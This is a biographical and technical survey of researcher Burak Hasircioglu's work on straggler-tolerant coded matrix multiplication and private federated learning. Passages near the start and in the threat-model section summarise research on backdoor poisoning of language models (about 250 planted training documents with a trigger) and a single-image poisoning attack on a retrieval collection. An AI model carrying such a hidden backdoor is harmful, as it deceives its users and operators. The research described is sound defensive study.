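# Burak Hasircioglu: a research career from coded computation to data poisoning

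## Education, employment and collaborators

Burak Hasircioglu (Hasırcıoğlu in Turkish) is an engineer who works on security and privacy in computing. He did a doctorate at Imperial College London on sharing large calculations among many computers, then joined the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence. In AI security he is known mostly for one paper from October 2025, on which he is one of thirteen authors. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) showed that about 250 planted documents in the training data can give a language model a backdoor, meaning unwanted behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The number hardly changed between models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Anthropic, the AI company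 that ran the study with the Turing and the UK government's AI Security Institute, called it the largest poisoning investigation to date.

That paper is not typical of his work. His entry in the bibliography csauthors.net lists 17 papers between 2018 and 2025. Seven are about multiplying matrices on many computers, six about privacy in machine learning, three about AI security, and one about software for industrial automation. The total slightly overstates his output, because a conference paper and its longer version can be listed separately. The security papers all date from 2025 and follow a longer run of work in which AI models hardly appear as a danger.

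### Early training and industry

Most of the dates come from Hasırcıoğlu's personal page. He finished a BSc in electrical and electronics engineering at Middle East Technical University (METU) in Ankara in June 2014, and an MSc in communication systems at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, in February 2017. *Burak Hasircioglu*, his doctoral student profile at Imperial College London, lists the same two degrees. From March to August 2016 he was a research intern in Baden-Dättwil, Switzerland, at ABB Corporate Research. ABB makes electrical and automation equipment for industry.

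His earliest listed paper probably came out of that internship, though it was published two years later. *Transparent Fault Tolerance for Real-Time Automation Systems* (Hasircioglu, Pignolet and Sivanthi, 2018) describes a framework for writing fault-tolerant software, which keeps running when something unexpected happens. Such software is laborious to write because someone has to decide which parts need a spare, how the system will detect that a part has failed, and how the spare will take over without holding up the machinery. With the framework, the developer writes only the application, as a set of small services, and states how much fault tolerance it needs. The framework supplies the mechanism. Hasircioglu and his colleagues thought this would suit mixed-criticality systems, where parts with very different requirements run side by side, such as an emergency stop and a status display.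 They also argued that products should reach the market sooner, because such systems normally need highly specialised developers and the framework would take this work off their hands.

The workshop paper's underlying problem, that components fail and users should not have to care, is recognisably the one he took up next, though a single paper is not enough to show a research programme. In between, he worked as a design engineer at Turkish Aerospace in Ankara from October 2017 to November 2018.

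### The doctorate at Imperial

In December 2018 Hasircioglu began doctoral study in Deniz Gündüz's Information Processing and Communications Lab at Imperial. Much of what he published there appeared in information theory journals and conferences. Information theory is the mathematical study of how much information a message carries, how far it can be compressed, and how reliably it can cross a channel that loses or corrupts part of it. Much of the field concerns how to get the most protection from the least redundancy. If a sender wants to send two numbers, *a* and *b*, over a line that may lose one message, sending each number twice takes four messages, but sending *a*, *b* and *a* + *b* takes only three, and the receiver can work out both numbers from any two of them.

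His doctoral work applies this kind of reasoning to calculations instead of messages, above all to multiplying two matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Machine learning depends heavily on this operation, and the amount of computation grows quickly with the size of the tables. *Generalized Multivariate Polynomial Codes for Distributed Matrix-Matrix Multiplication* (Gómez-Vilardebó, Hasırcıoğlu and Gündüz, 2024) gives the count as roughly *r*₀ × *r*₁ × *r*₂ multiplications of single numbers for a table of *r*₀ rows and *r*₁ columns times one of *r*₁ rows and *r*₂ columns. Doubling all three dimensions therefore makes the job eight times as large. A single server takes too long to multiply tables built from big datasets, so a coordinating computer, the master, cuts the tables into blocks, sends the blocks to other computers, called workers, and assembles the answer from the products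 they return.

Large clusters often consist of cheap, unreliable machines, and memory bottlenecks, uneven loads and hardware faults make it hard to predict when any one of them will finish. A worker that answers late, or not at all, is called a straggler. If the master needs every block, it has to wait for the slowest worker. If each of 100 workers has an independent 1% chance of stalling, the chance that at least one stalls is about 63%. Giving the same block to several workers helps but is wasteful, because a spare copy can replace only that block. Coded computation instead sends out mathematical combinations of blocks, so that any finished piece can replace any late one, much as *a* + *b* can replace either number when the other is known.

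Hasircioglu developed this line of work with Gündüz and with Jesús Gómez-Vilardebó of the Centre Tecnològic de Telecomunicacions de Catalunya, a research centre in Barcelona. The three published together from 2020 to 2024. Gündüz, who was his thesis adviser, is a co-author on nine of the ten papers on Hasircioglu's personal page, all except the one on automation software. His collaborators on the privacy papers also included Mohammad Malekzadeh, the first author of a 2021 paper on learning from medical data, and Selim Yilmaz, who led work on devices that pool their predictions by radio.

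From June to December 2022 he was an applied scientist intern at Amazon Web Services in New York. His thesis, *Efficient, secure and private distributed computation and machine learning*, followed in January 2024, and Imperial awarded the degree that May. Imperial and TÜBİTAK, Türkiye's scientific research council, sponsored the work. The research has two parts. One introduces bivariate polynomial codes, a way of coding matrix multiplication that makes use even of stragglers, the slow machines in a distributed system. The other is on federated learning, in which many parties train one model together without moving their data.

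### The move to the Turing

The date he changed employer is harder to establish. *Communication Efficient Private Federated Learning Using Dithering* (Hasırcıoğlu and Gündüz, 2023), from September 2023, lists only Imperial as his affiliation. A copy of his personal page saved in May 2024 describes him as both a research assistant at the Turing and a PhD student at Imperial. The simplest reading is that he started at the Turing between those two dates, before he formally had the degree. The job title fits, since British institutions often appoint people as research assistants while a doctorate is pending and as research associates afterwards.

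None of this is proof, because authors sometimes credit the institution where they did the work instead of the one they have since joined. According to a footnote in *Private Collaborative Edge Inference via Over-the-Air Computation* (Yilmaz, Hasırcıoğlu and colleagues, 2024), he was at the Turing but had done the research as a student at Imperial. The September 2023 paper has no such footnote, which is weak evidence that he had not yet moved.

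After that, the only evidence of his employment comes from the author lists of papers. He gave the Turing as his affiliation on the matrix paper of November 2024 and on all three security papers of 2025. The most recent evidence is a revision of one of these, which cites download figures for the month up to 16 October 2025. No source found gives his exact start date, a job title after research assistant, or his workplace now, at the end of 2026. His own page still describes him as a doctoral student and lists no publications after 2024.

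Two of his co-authors at the Alan Turing Institute, Chris Hicks and Vasilios Mavroudis, jointly lead its AI for Cyber Defence research centre. According to the institute's job advertisement *Research Associate, Machine Learning for Security and Privacy*, the centre aims to develop autonomous, resilient cyber defence, mainly through deep reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. In a speaker profile for the institute, Hicks adds large language models to the methods and says the work produces autonomous agents that improve the security and privacy of digital systems. Mavroudis's listed interests include AI safety, systems security and autonomous cyber agents.

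This description of the centre doesn't show what the Turing hired Hasircioglu to do. His papers list the institute, not the centre, as his affiliation. The two experimental studies he has published from there concern attacks through data, which is quite different from training a program to defend a network.

Hicks and Mavroudis co-wrote all three of his security papers. Ezzeldin Shereen, also of the Turing, co-wrote the two about data poisoning, the planting of harmful material in data that an AI system learns from or consults. *One Pic is All it Takes* (Shereen, Ristea and colleagues, 2025) has six authors, all with a Turing affiliation; Dan Ristea also belonged to University College London, and Shae McFadden to both University College and King's College London. The 250-document study has thirteen authors, six of whom came from the Turing, including Carlos Mougan and Ed Chapman.

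The remaining paper, *From Promise to Peril* (Abuadbba, Hicks and colleagues, 2025), is a position paper written with researchers at Data61, the digital research arm of Australia's national science agency CSIRO, and one at Loughborough University. It considered what language models would do for red teams, which imitate attackers to test an organisation's defences, and for blue teams, which run those defences. It covered seven kinds of attacker activity from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue, and the six defensive functions of a framework from the US standards institute NIST. It concluded that the models wrote fluently and were useful for narrow tasks such as drafting reports, but were brittle in long operations. For example, a model might forget what it had already done and encrypt the same data twice, which could lock the owner out for good. The paper recommended keeping humans in the loop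 and warned that the same tools would lower the skill an attacker needs. That warning has held up better than the judgement about brittleness, which applied to the models of mid-2025. Later models are far better at long, multi-stage operations.

Hasircioglu is fifth of seven authors on the paper, and no interview or essay of his own on AI risk is known, so the paper should not be treated as his personal view of the subject. When the 250-document study came out, the comment from the Turing in Expert Insights' *It’s Much Easier To Poison AI Models Than Previously Thought* came from Mavroudis and Hicks.

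### Failing, spying and poisoning

Engineers in all these fields begin by writing down a threat model, which states what they assume an attacker knows, controls and wants. A proof of security covers only the attacker in that model. The problems that Hasircioglu's papers guard against change over the years, and a method that handles one kind can be useless against another.

A worker that fails but is not adversarial sends its result to the master late or never. Well-designed redundancy is enough to make up for late or missing results, without any need for secrecy.

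A worker may return every result correctly and on time, but keep a copy of whatever passes through it and study the copy. Such a party is usually called "honest but curious". Redundancy doesn't help here, since nothing is missing, so the remedy has to limit what the worker can learn. *Bivariate Polynomial Codes for Secure Distributed Matrix Multiplication* (2021), another paper with Gündüz and Gómez-Vilardebó, describes how the master can hide the matrices from such workers by mixing blocks of random numbers with the real ones before sending anything out. Who counts as curious varies from paper to paper, and a system that is safe under one assumption may leak under another. In their federated learning paper, Hasırcıoğlu and Gündüz trusted the central server and protected the participants from one another. In the work that Yilmaz led, the server might spy, so the participants' own models need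 protection.

The 2025 poisoning papers assume a different threat, in which the data is corrupted even though every computer may work correctly. Shereen and colleagues' attacker can add one image to the collection of documents that an AI system consults, either from inside the organisation or by publishing it somewhere the operator is likely to collect it. The users' questions are innocent, but the operator wrongly trusts the collection. In the 250-document study, the attacker can alter a fixed number of training documents and wants the model to behave normally whenever the trigger is absent. In either case, spare workers would only reproduce the poisoned result more reliably. Hiding the data from the machines that process it would not correct the data, and might make the planted item harder to find.

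## Multiplying large matrices on unreliable computers

Hasircioglu used the bivariate polynomial codes from his thesis to handle both workers that return results late and workers that try to learn the data they process. These codes are built on polynomials in two variables. Their main advantage is that a worker can do more useful work with the same amount of stored data, so fast workers don't run out of tasks.

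### Codes with one variable

Suppose the master cuts matrix A into two blocks of rows, A₀ and A₁, and matrix B into two blocks of columns, B₀ and B₁. The full result consists of the four smaller products A₀B₀, A₀B₁, A₁B₀ and A₁B₁. Giving each product to two workers takes eight workers, and the job still fails if both workers assigned the same product stall.

Yu, Maddah-Ali and Avestimehr (2017), in *Polynomial Codes*, needed only five workers, any four of which are enough. They give each worker a different number *i* and send it the two mixtures A₀ + *i*A₁ and B₀ + *i*²B₁. The worker multiplies them and returns

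A₀B₀ + *i*A₁B₀ + *i*²A₀B₁ + *i*³A₁B₁.

This is the value at *i* of a cubic polynomial whose four coefficients are the products the master needs. Four points determine a cubic, just as two determine a line, so the master can compute the coefficients from any four answers. The square in B₀ + *i*²B₁ gives each product a different power of *i*. If B₁ were multiplied by *i* instead, A₁B₀ and A₀B₁ would both be multiplied by *i*, and the master could recover only their sum.

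If the master cuts A into *K* blocks and B into *L* blocks, any *KL* answers are enough, however many workers there are. This number, the code's recovery threshold, can't be lower when each worker returns one block, because each answer is only 1/*KL* the size of the full result. Earlier codes had thresholds that rose with the number of workers.

Yu and his co-authors also tested their code on Amazon's cloud by multiplying two 4000-by-4000 matrices on 17 workers. Each worker held a quarter of each matrix, so the master needed 16 answers. A background task slowed one randomly chosen worker to about half speed. Compared with an uncoded run on 16 workers, the code cut the tail latency (the time the slowest runs take) by 37%, including decoding time. Having one slow worker and one spare is close to the ideal case for such a code, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform on clusters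 with less predictable delays.

### The work that slow workers have already done

Once the master has 16 answers, it ignores the seventeenth worker's work. Hasircioglu, Gomez-Vilardebo and Gunduz (2020), in *Bivariate Polynomial Coding for Exploiting Stragglers in Heterogeneous Coded Computing Systems*, objected that this wastes a lot of computation, because servers in practice rarely stop altogether and a straggler may be most of the way through its task.

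The obvious remedy is to cut the matrices into smaller blocks, give each worker several products to compute, and have it return each one as soon as it is ready. When the master receives the last result it needs, every other worker is then partway through at most one small product.

Storage is a difficulty with one-variable codes because the two mixtures that a worker multiplies must come from the same point. If a worker holds mixtures for points 1 and 2, it can't usefully multiply the A-mixture for point 1 by the B-mixture for point 2, since the result is not a value of the polynomial that the master is trying to recover. Each coded block can therefore be used in only one product, so a worker must store *m* coded blocks of each matrix to compute *m* products.

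This quickly uses up storage. If A and B are split into 10 blocks each, a worker that stores 10 coded blocks of each holds as much data as the two original matrices together, yet it can return only 10 of the 100 products. It would need ten times that storage to do the whole job alone. The master also has to send all these blocks, so communication is wasted too.

### Adding a second variable

Hasircioglu and colleagues gave each matrix its own variable. With four blocks in each matrix, the master forms

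A(*x*) = A₀ + A₁*x* + A₂*x*² + A₃*x*³

B(*y*) = B₀ + B₁*y* + B₂*y*² + B₃*y*³.

In the product A(*x*)B(*y*), each of the 16 block products is the coefficient of a different combination of powers. For example, A₂B₃ is the coefficient of *x*²*y*³. These 16 block products are the only coefficients, and the master needs all of them.

Any coded block of A can now be usefully multiplied by any coded block of B, because the result is always a value of this same polynomial at some pair (*x*, *y*). A worker that holds A(*x*₁), A(*x*₂), B(*y*₁) and B(*y*₂) can return four useful products, compared with two from the same storage under a one-variable code. Six such workers can supply up to 24 answers, more than the 16 needed, whereas six workers with the one-variable code could supply only 12 and would never finish. As far as the three authors knew, nobody had used polynomials in several variables this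 way to multiply matrices before.

### Why the order of computation matters

Answers from any 16 different points determine a one-variable polynomial with 16 coefficients. With two variables, 16 answers may not be enough, because some of the 16 equations they give the master can be redundant. For example, the master can work out A₀B(*y*₁), A₁B(*y*₁), A₂B(*y*₁) and A₃B(*y*₁) from four answers that involve the same coded block B(*y*₁), so a fifth answer involving that block adds nothing.

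One of the paper's schemes arranges all the workers' points in a rectangular grid, where a complete set of rows and columns always gives a solution. Workers share coded blocks in this arrangement, so their answers are often redundant. In the paper's illustration, with 10 blocks per matrix and 15 workers, the master could not recover the 100 products even after receiving 110 answers.

The other schemes give every worker its own points and prescribe the order in which it multiplies. Under the "vertical" order, a worker must pair its first coded block of A with a full set of *L* blocks of B before starting on its second block of A, which makes every answer useful. But the worker in the example above holds only two blocks of B, so it could never move on to A(*x*₂). With room for four blocks, it can do no better than hold one block of A and three of B and return three products. The "horizontal"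 order has the same restriction with A and B swapped.

A later version of the paper relaxed this with zig-zag orders, in which the worker only has to go through a smaller batch of μ blocks of B before moving to the next block of A. The example meets this requirement with μ = 2, since the worker computes A(*x*₁)B(*y*₁), A(*x*₁)B(*y*₂), A(*x*₂)B(*y*₁) and A(*x*₂)B(*y*₂), in that order. In the worst case this scheme needs *KL* + (μ − 2)(*L*/μ − 1) answers, which is 16 here.

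| Scheme (4 blocks per matrix, room for 4 coded blocks) | Blocks of A + B held | Products per worker | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One variable | 2 + 2 | 2 | Any 16 |
| Two variables, rectangular grid | 2 + 2 | 4 | 16 or more, depending on which arrive |
| Two variables, vertical order | 1 + 3 | 3 | 16 |
| Two variables, zig-zag order, μ = 2 | 2 + 2 | 4 | 16 |

Larger batches leave some answers unused. If each matrix is split into eight blocks and each worker can store eight coded blocks, μ = 4 lets a worker store four from each matrix and return 16 products, but the master may need 66 answers instead of 64. With μ = 2 the master needs only 64, but the worker has to store six blocks of A and two of B. It can then return only 12 products, which is still three times as many as the one-variable code allows.

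Even with a prescribed order, the guarantee holds only for "almost all" choices of points. The equations have a unique solution if their determinant, a single number computed from the coefficients, is not zero. The determinant is a polynomial in the points, and a polynomial is nonzero almost everywhere unless it is always zero. So the proof only has to show that the determinant is not always zero. Hasircioglu and his co-authors did this by merging the workers' points one at a time and tracking how the determinant changes. The prescribed order ensures that each merger leaves one term that nothing cancels. On a real machine, with finite precision, randomly chosen points can still fail, though very rarely. The master can then wait for another answer and try again.

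### Simulated computation times

The paper compares the schemes by simulation, with 10 blocks per matrix, 15 workers, and 10,000 runs for each amount of storage. In its first version, the vertical and horizontal orders finished up to 5.4 times faster than the one-variable code and up to 1.5 times faster than the rectangular grid. They were slower than the grid when storage was very small. For instance, with room for eight coded blocks, a grid worker can return 16 products, while a vertical-order worker can return only seven.

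The zig-zag orders largely removed this weakness. With μ = 5, they were the fastest at low storage and only slightly slower than the simpler orders at higher storage. If anything, the simulation understated their speed, because it always made the master wait for the worst-case 103 answers instead of 100. At medium and high storage, the ordered schemes came close to the best time any two-variable code could achieve. The shape of the matrices also matters. When the blocks of B were twice as large as those of A, the vertical order did little better than the one-variable code at low and medium storage, while the horizontal order did well.

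Whether real clusters would see similar speed-ups depends on how closely their delays match those in the simulation. The simulation drew each worker's speed from a shifted exponential distribution, a standard choice in this field. A worker's time per product is a fixed minimum plus a random extra that is usually moderate but occasionally very long. With the chosen values, the slowest tenth of workers take more than 20 times as long per product as the fastest tenth. The fast workers then have to do most of the job, so a code that lets them run out of data will inevitably perform poorly in this simulation. The authors chose such uneven speeds because they had volunteer computing, peer-to-peer systems and edge devices in mind. They noted that when machines are about equally fast, as they often are in commercial clouds, careful scheduling without any code may work better. They also left out communication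 time and differences in decoding time.

### Hiding the matrices from the workers

Coding alone does not hide the matrices, because a coded block is still a mixture of real data. In *Speeding Up Private Distributed Matrix Multiplication via Bivariate Polynomial Codes* (2021), Hasırcıoğlu, Gómez-Vilardebó and Gündüz adapted the code to protect the matrices from honest-but-curious workers. They expanded the work in *Bivariate Polynomial Codes for Secure Distributed Matrix Multiplication*. They assume that up to *T* workers may pool what they have received.

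The master adds *T* blocks of random numbers to A(*x*) as extra coefficients. Each worker receives one coded block of A, so *T* colluding workers have *T* mixtures containing *T* unknown random blocks, just enough to make the mixtures look like pure noise. This works because the arithmetic takes place in a finite field, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock and adding a uniformly random number to a secret one makes every result equally likely. B needs *mT* random blocks because each worker holds *m* coded blocks of it. The *T* workers then learn nothing about A or B, however much computing power they have, but the protection doesn't extend to larger groups. Differential privacy, which the next section explains, instead limits what a published result reveals about any one person.

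The random blocks add unknowns, so the master needs more answers, and the threshold rises from *KL* to (*K* + *T*)*L* + *m*(*K* + *T* − 1). In the example with four blocks per matrix and room for four coded blocks on each worker, protecting only against single curious workers means *T* = 1. Each worker holds one block of A and three of B and returns three answers. The master needs 32 answers instead of 16, which takes at least 11 workers, compared with four without secrecy.

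With 100 blocks per matrix, 30 colluding workers and 100 products per worker, the secure code needs 25,900 answers. A more direct extension of the earlier code would need 160,000, and 10,000 would be enough without secrecy. In exchange for needing fewer answers than the direct extension, the secure code uses more storage. A worker needs *m* + 1 coded blocks for *m* products, compared with about 2√*m* for the direct extension and 2*m* for a one-variable code.

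They compared the secure bivariate code with two other codes in simulations with 450 workers in six speed classes, 100 blocks per matrix and up to 30 colluding workers. One was GASP, a secure one-variable code that they had adapted so that each worker could do several tasks. The other was a rateless code, which sorts workers into groups by speed and hands out work in rounds. The bivariate code could finish with much less data sent to the workers than either of them. But when the master could send plenty of data, the adapted GASP code was substantially faster if the user chose a good number of tasks per worker. The rateless code was sometimes slightly faster too, but it performed much worse once each worker had even a 0.1% chance per round of changing speed.

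The case for the secure bivariate code is therefore strongest when bandwidth is limited and the workers differ in speed. In the 2021 conference paper's smaller simulation, which used 51 workers, the code improved little on GASP when all workers were equally fast.

### Limits and later work

Numerical stability remained an open problem. The 2020 code works with real numbers, which computers round off, and solving a large set of polynomial equations can magnify the rounding errors until the answer is useless. Hasircioglu and colleagues pointed out that simply inverting the matrix of equations might do this, suggested more careful methods such as Newton interpolation, and left the problem to future research. Yu and colleagues had proposed converting the inputs to whole numbers in a finite field to avoid rounding during the calculation. The secure code already works in such a field, but real-valued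 data would need the same conversion first.

The early codes also cut A only into blocks of rows and B only into blocks of columns. In 2024 Gómez-Vilardebó and colleagues extended them to matrices cut in both directions, where each block of the result is a sum of several products. If every dimension is cut into four, there are 64 block products. A one-variable code needs 67 answers, but the master must send about 4.2 times as much data as the original matrices contain. Their three-variable code reduces this to 1.75 times but needs 112 answers. This assumes that the master can send a block once and reach all workers, as over a radio link.

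Other researchers have used several variables for different reasons. *HerA Scheme* (2023) is a secure multiplication method with evaluation points from a Hermitian curve over a finite field. In a one-variable code every worker needs its own point, so a small field limits the number of workers. The codes in *Distributed matrix multiplication with straggler tolerance over very small field* (2024) use several variables to remove that limit.

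Hasircioglu's co-author Gómez-Vilardebò (2026) extended the approach to chains of matrices in *Multivariate Polynomial Codes for Efficient Matrix Chain Multiplication in Distributed Systems*. These codes also reduce storage but require more computation, and the trade-off is steeper. For a chain of four matrices, each cut in two in both directions, a one-variable code needs 39 answers and 39 stored blocks of each matrix. One of the new codes needs 256 answers but only four stored blocks of each matrix if the workers share a memory. If 16 workers have separate memories, the storage rises to 32 blocks per matrix, which removes most of the saving. The saving becomes worthwhile when the matrices are cut more finely, because the one-variable code's storage grows much faster, though the extra computation grows as well.

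## Training models on data that stays private

The secure matrix codes hide data from the computers that process it, but the result can still leak information about it. For example, people who can query a trained model may learn something about its training data. In the second half of his thesis, Hasircioglu worked on this problem in federated learning, where the training data stays with its owners.

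The data owners, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or companies. In each round of training, a central server sends them the current model. Each client picks a random batch of its own records and computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change each parameter to reduce the model's error on that batch. The clients send their gradients to the server, which averages them, adjusts the model and starts the next round.

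The records never move, but the gradients depend on them. If a batch holds a single image, someone who sees the gradient and knows the model can search for an image that would produce the same gradient. Researchers have reconstructed training examples from gradients, and the finished model can also leak personal details.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy sets a limit on this leak. Take any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record. A randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outcomes,

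Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

With ε = 1, one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most *e* (about 2.72), apart from δ, a very small allowance for failure. If an outcome has a 10% chance without Alice's record, its chance with the record is between about 3.7% and 27%. Someone who starts out 50% sure that Alice is in the data can end up at most 73% sure.

The factor grows quickly, reaching about 1,100 at ε = 7. Yilmaz and colleagues preferred an ε of 1 or less for a strong guarantee, but cited experiments in which even ε = 8 weakened attacks that test whether a record was in the training data.

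The usual method scales down any record's gradient that exceeds a fixed length, so that no single record has too much influence, and then adds random noise from a normal distribution. The noise makes the model less accurate, and every round leaks a little more, so a whole training run has a larger ε than one round. In his three thesis papers on the subject, all written with Gündüz, Hasircioglu tries to use less noise or to make the noise useful in another way.

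Their guarantees cover single records. That is enough for a hospital with one record per patient, but it gives weaker protection to someone whose phone holds a thousand personal photos. Differential privacy also limits only what leaks out of training and was not designed to stop data poisoning.

### Adding signals in the air

Radio systems normally give each device its own time slot or frequency so that signals don't interfere. Over-the-air computation uses the interference. If three devices send 2, 5 and −1 at the same time, the receiver picks up their sum, 6. A server that needs only the sum gets it in one transmission, without receiving the separate numbers.

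In *Private Wireless Federated Learning with Anonymous Over-the-Air Computation*, Hasırcıoğlu and Gündüz (2020) used over-the-air computation to hide which devices took part as well. In each round, a random subset of the devices transmits, and each uses a random part of its data. The devices scale their gradients by the total number of records in the round, so the server can't tell from the strength of the combined signal how many devices transmitted. Because the server then can't link a record to a device, the random selection itself adds privacy.

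Each device also adds a small part of the noise. If two of 20 devices fail to transmit, the standard deviation of the total noise falls by only about 5%.

This scheme protects the devices' data from a curious server. The devices have to trust one another, because they all know how many are taking part and each relies on the others' noise. The server must have only one antenna, since several could reveal the direction of each signal, but it may lie about the quality of the radio channel to make the devices transmit more strongly. To deal with this, Hasırcıoğlu and Gündüz left the channel's natural noise out of their privacy calculation and counted only the noise the devices add.

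They calculated ε for this scheme but did not train a model with it. When at least half of the records entered each round, the total ε exceeded 100. By the definition above, an ε of 100 allows a change by a factor of e^100, a number with 44 digits, so the guarantee means practically nothing. They mistakenly described the factor as 100. With much smaller samples, ε fell to a range they considered acceptable, and they thought a sampling rate of around 1% was realistic for large networks.

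The devices also need to know how much their signals will weaken on the way so they can correct for it. Oksuz, Molinari and colleagues later proposed a method that avoids reconstructing those channel effects (*Federated Learning in Wireless Networks via Over-the-Air Computations*, 2023).

### Privacy from random sampling

Sampling helps because a record that stays out of a round can't affect it. Suppose that a training step has ε = 1 and that each record enters it with probability *q* = 0.1. Nine times out of ten, Alice's record plays no part. Otherwise it can raise the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to 2.72. Overall, the factor is at most 0.9 + 0.1 × 2.72, or about 1.17, which gives

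ε′ = ln(1 + *q*(e^ε − 1)) ≈ 0.16.

δ shrinks as well, to a tenth of its former value. The benefit depends on nobody finding out which records entered the step.

This formula assumes that each record enters a training round independently of the others. That often isn't true in federated learning, because clients also drop in and out. If a client takes part with probability *p* = 0.1 and then uses each of its records with probability *q* = 0.1, each record has a 1% chance of entering the round. But once an observer knows that one of the client's records was used, the chance that each of the others was used rises to 10%.

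In *Privacy Amplification via Random Participation in Federated Learning*, Hasırcıoğlu and Gündüz (2022) worked out the combined effect of the two draws. The result lies between two simpler cases. In the better case, someone shuffles all the clients' data together before every round, so the two draws act like a single 1% draw. In the worse case, everyone knows which clients took part.

The guarantee falls between these cases, depending on how many records a participating client typically contributes. It was very close to the better case when clients contributed one record on average, but almost the same as the worse case when they contributed ten, because a large contribution shifts the sum enough to reveal that the client took part. The 2020 paper had treated the two draws as a single one, so its ε values probably understate the privacy loss for devices that contribute many records.

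The analysis assumes a trusted server that adds the noise, and private channels that keep outsiders from seeing which clients are sending. It protects each client's records from the other clients and from anyone who sees the final model. If the server isn't trustworthy, clients that skip a round can send it pure noise to hide their absence. Every client must then add its own noise, which reduces accuracy, and the saving in communication disappears.

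For their experiments, Hasırcıoğlu and Gündüz used EMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits and letters in 62 classes. They required ε = 0.015 and δ = 10⁻⁶ in every round, with about 70 records per round, and compared how much noise three ways of calculating the privacy called for:

| What the calculation takes into account | Noise with 23,264 clients, 30 records each | Noise with 697 clients, 1,000 records each |
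|---|---|---|
| Sampling of records only | 22.4 | 1.103 |
| Both draws, with participants known | 7.65 | 0.873 |
| Both draws, with participants hidden | 1.065 | 0.646 |

The noise figures are standard deviations, on a scale where one record can contribute at most 1. In the first setting, the joint analysis needed about a twentieth of the noise that record sampling alone would require, and the model was much more accurate. The gain was smaller in the second setting, where each client used only about one record in a thousand and record sampling already accounted for most of the noise reduction. The paper plots the accuracies but gives no exact figures.

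For a fixed number of records per round, privacy is best when every client takes part and uses very few records. Hasırcıoğlu and Gündüz did not recommend this for large networks, because having millions of phones take part in thousands of rounds would waste energy and congest the network. Their result is useful mainly because operators of such systems already sample clients for practical reasons, and can now count the privacy that sampling provides.

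### Rounding errors as privacy noise

Gradients are long lists of numbers, so sending them takes a lot of bandwidth. Rounding the numbers reduces the amount of data but introduces an error, and privacy noise adds a second one. In their 2023 paper, Hasırcıoğlu and Gündüz used the rounding error as the privacy noise.

They used subtractive dithering. Suppose a client wants to send 0.3 but can only send values one unit apart, such as −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Ordinary rounding always gives 0.5, an error of 0.2. With dithering, the client and the server first use a shared random generator to draw the same number between −0.5 and 0.5, say 0.4. The client adds it to get 0.7, rounds to 0.5 and sends that. The server subtracts 0.4 and gets 0.1, an error of −0.2. If the shared number is −0.2 instead, the client rounds 0.1 to 0.5 and the server gets 0.7, an error of 0.4. Over many draws, every error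 between −0.5 and 0.5 is equally likely, whatever the original number was.

An error like this can't provide differential privacy in the usual way. It can't exceed a fixed size, so some results would be possible with Alice's record and impossible without it. The scheme therefore also randomizes the distance between the allowed values for each number, using a distribution that makes the mixture of wide and narrow errors an exact bell curve. To anyone who doesn't know the shared random numbers, the server's result looks like the true gradient plus normally distributed noise.

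The client only has to send the position of the rounded value. If gradients lie between −2 and 2 and the allowed values are one unit apart, there are six possible positions, so sending one takes three bits instead of the 64 in a double-precision number.

The server has the shared numbers, so the scheme protects clients only from each other and from users of the final model. Hasırcıoğlu and Gündüz suggested it for cases where a trusted body such as a regulator runs the server, or where a company trains on its own data across many machines and worries only about leaks from the released model.

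They tested it on small image-recognition networks with δ = 10⁻⁶, using handwritten digits (MNIST), EMNIST, and small colour photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10):

| Dataset | Final ε | Accuracy with dithering | Accuracy with 64-bit numbers and noise added by the server | Accuracy without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.45 | 91.4% | 92.0% | 98.9% |
| EMNIST | 0.95 | 70.2% | 70.0% | 85.1% |
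| CIFAR-10 | 7.03 | 51.7% | 50.9% | 81.0% |

Privacy protection reduced accuracy substantially, especially on CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell by 29 points even though the privacy guarantee was weak. Dithering caused almost no further loss.

The clients sent between 5.5 and 12 times less data than with 64-bit numbers, or roughly 5 to 12 bits per number. But neural networks usually train with 32 or 16 bits, and compared with 16-bit numbers, the clients would send only 1.4 to 3 times less. The paper also reports that each client must send more bits as the number of clients grows, which is hard to reconcile with its own formulas. With more clients, each can add more noise for the same overall privacy, so it should be able to round more coarsely and send less.

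These accuracies come from the small networks of the time, but research on the method has continued. *Communication-Efficient and Privacy-Adaptable Mechanism for Federated Learning* (2025) and *Communication-Efficient and Privacy-Adaptable Mechanism* (2026) both cite the dithering paper, alongside several other schemes that combine compression with privacy. The dithering paper left open how to extend the method to servers that clients don't trust.

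### Medical images and shared predictions

Hasircioglu also worked on two related projects outside the three thesis papers. *Dopamine* (2021), by Malekzadeh, Hasircioglu, Nitish Mital, Kunal Katarya, Mehmet Emre Ozfatura and Gündüz, applied private federated learning to hospital data. They simulated ten hospitals, each with 293 retina scans, that jointly trained a network to grade diabetic eye disease into five levels.

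In their design, patients trust only their own hospital. The hospitals encrypt their updates so that the server can add them up but its operator can't read them individually. Because the server sees only the total, each of the ten hospitals needs to add just a tenth of the noise variance it would need alone. The design assumes that the hospitals follow the protocol and don't collude with each other. Each hospital can subtract its own share of the noise from the total, so the privacy guarantee against another hospital is about 5% weaker in ε.

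Dopamine was more accurate than a version in which each hospital protected its data separately, and its ε was close to that of training on pooled data. The network reached about 80% accuracy without privacy. The team acknowledged a considerable gap between private and non-private federated learning, and hoped larger datasets would narrow it. They had built the encrypted addition but not yet combined it with the training system. Malekzadeh and colleagues listed that step as in progress in slides for a challenge run by the International Telecommunication Union.

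The other project, *Over-the-Air Ensemble Inference with Model Privacy* (Yilmaz, Hasırcıoğlu and Gündüz, 2022), concerned models that were already trained. Twenty devices, each with its own model, receive the same image and vote on what it shows. They add noise to their votes and transmit at the same time, so the server receives only the noisy vote count. This protects their models, and indirectly their training data, from a server that tries to infer them, but the devices must trust each other.

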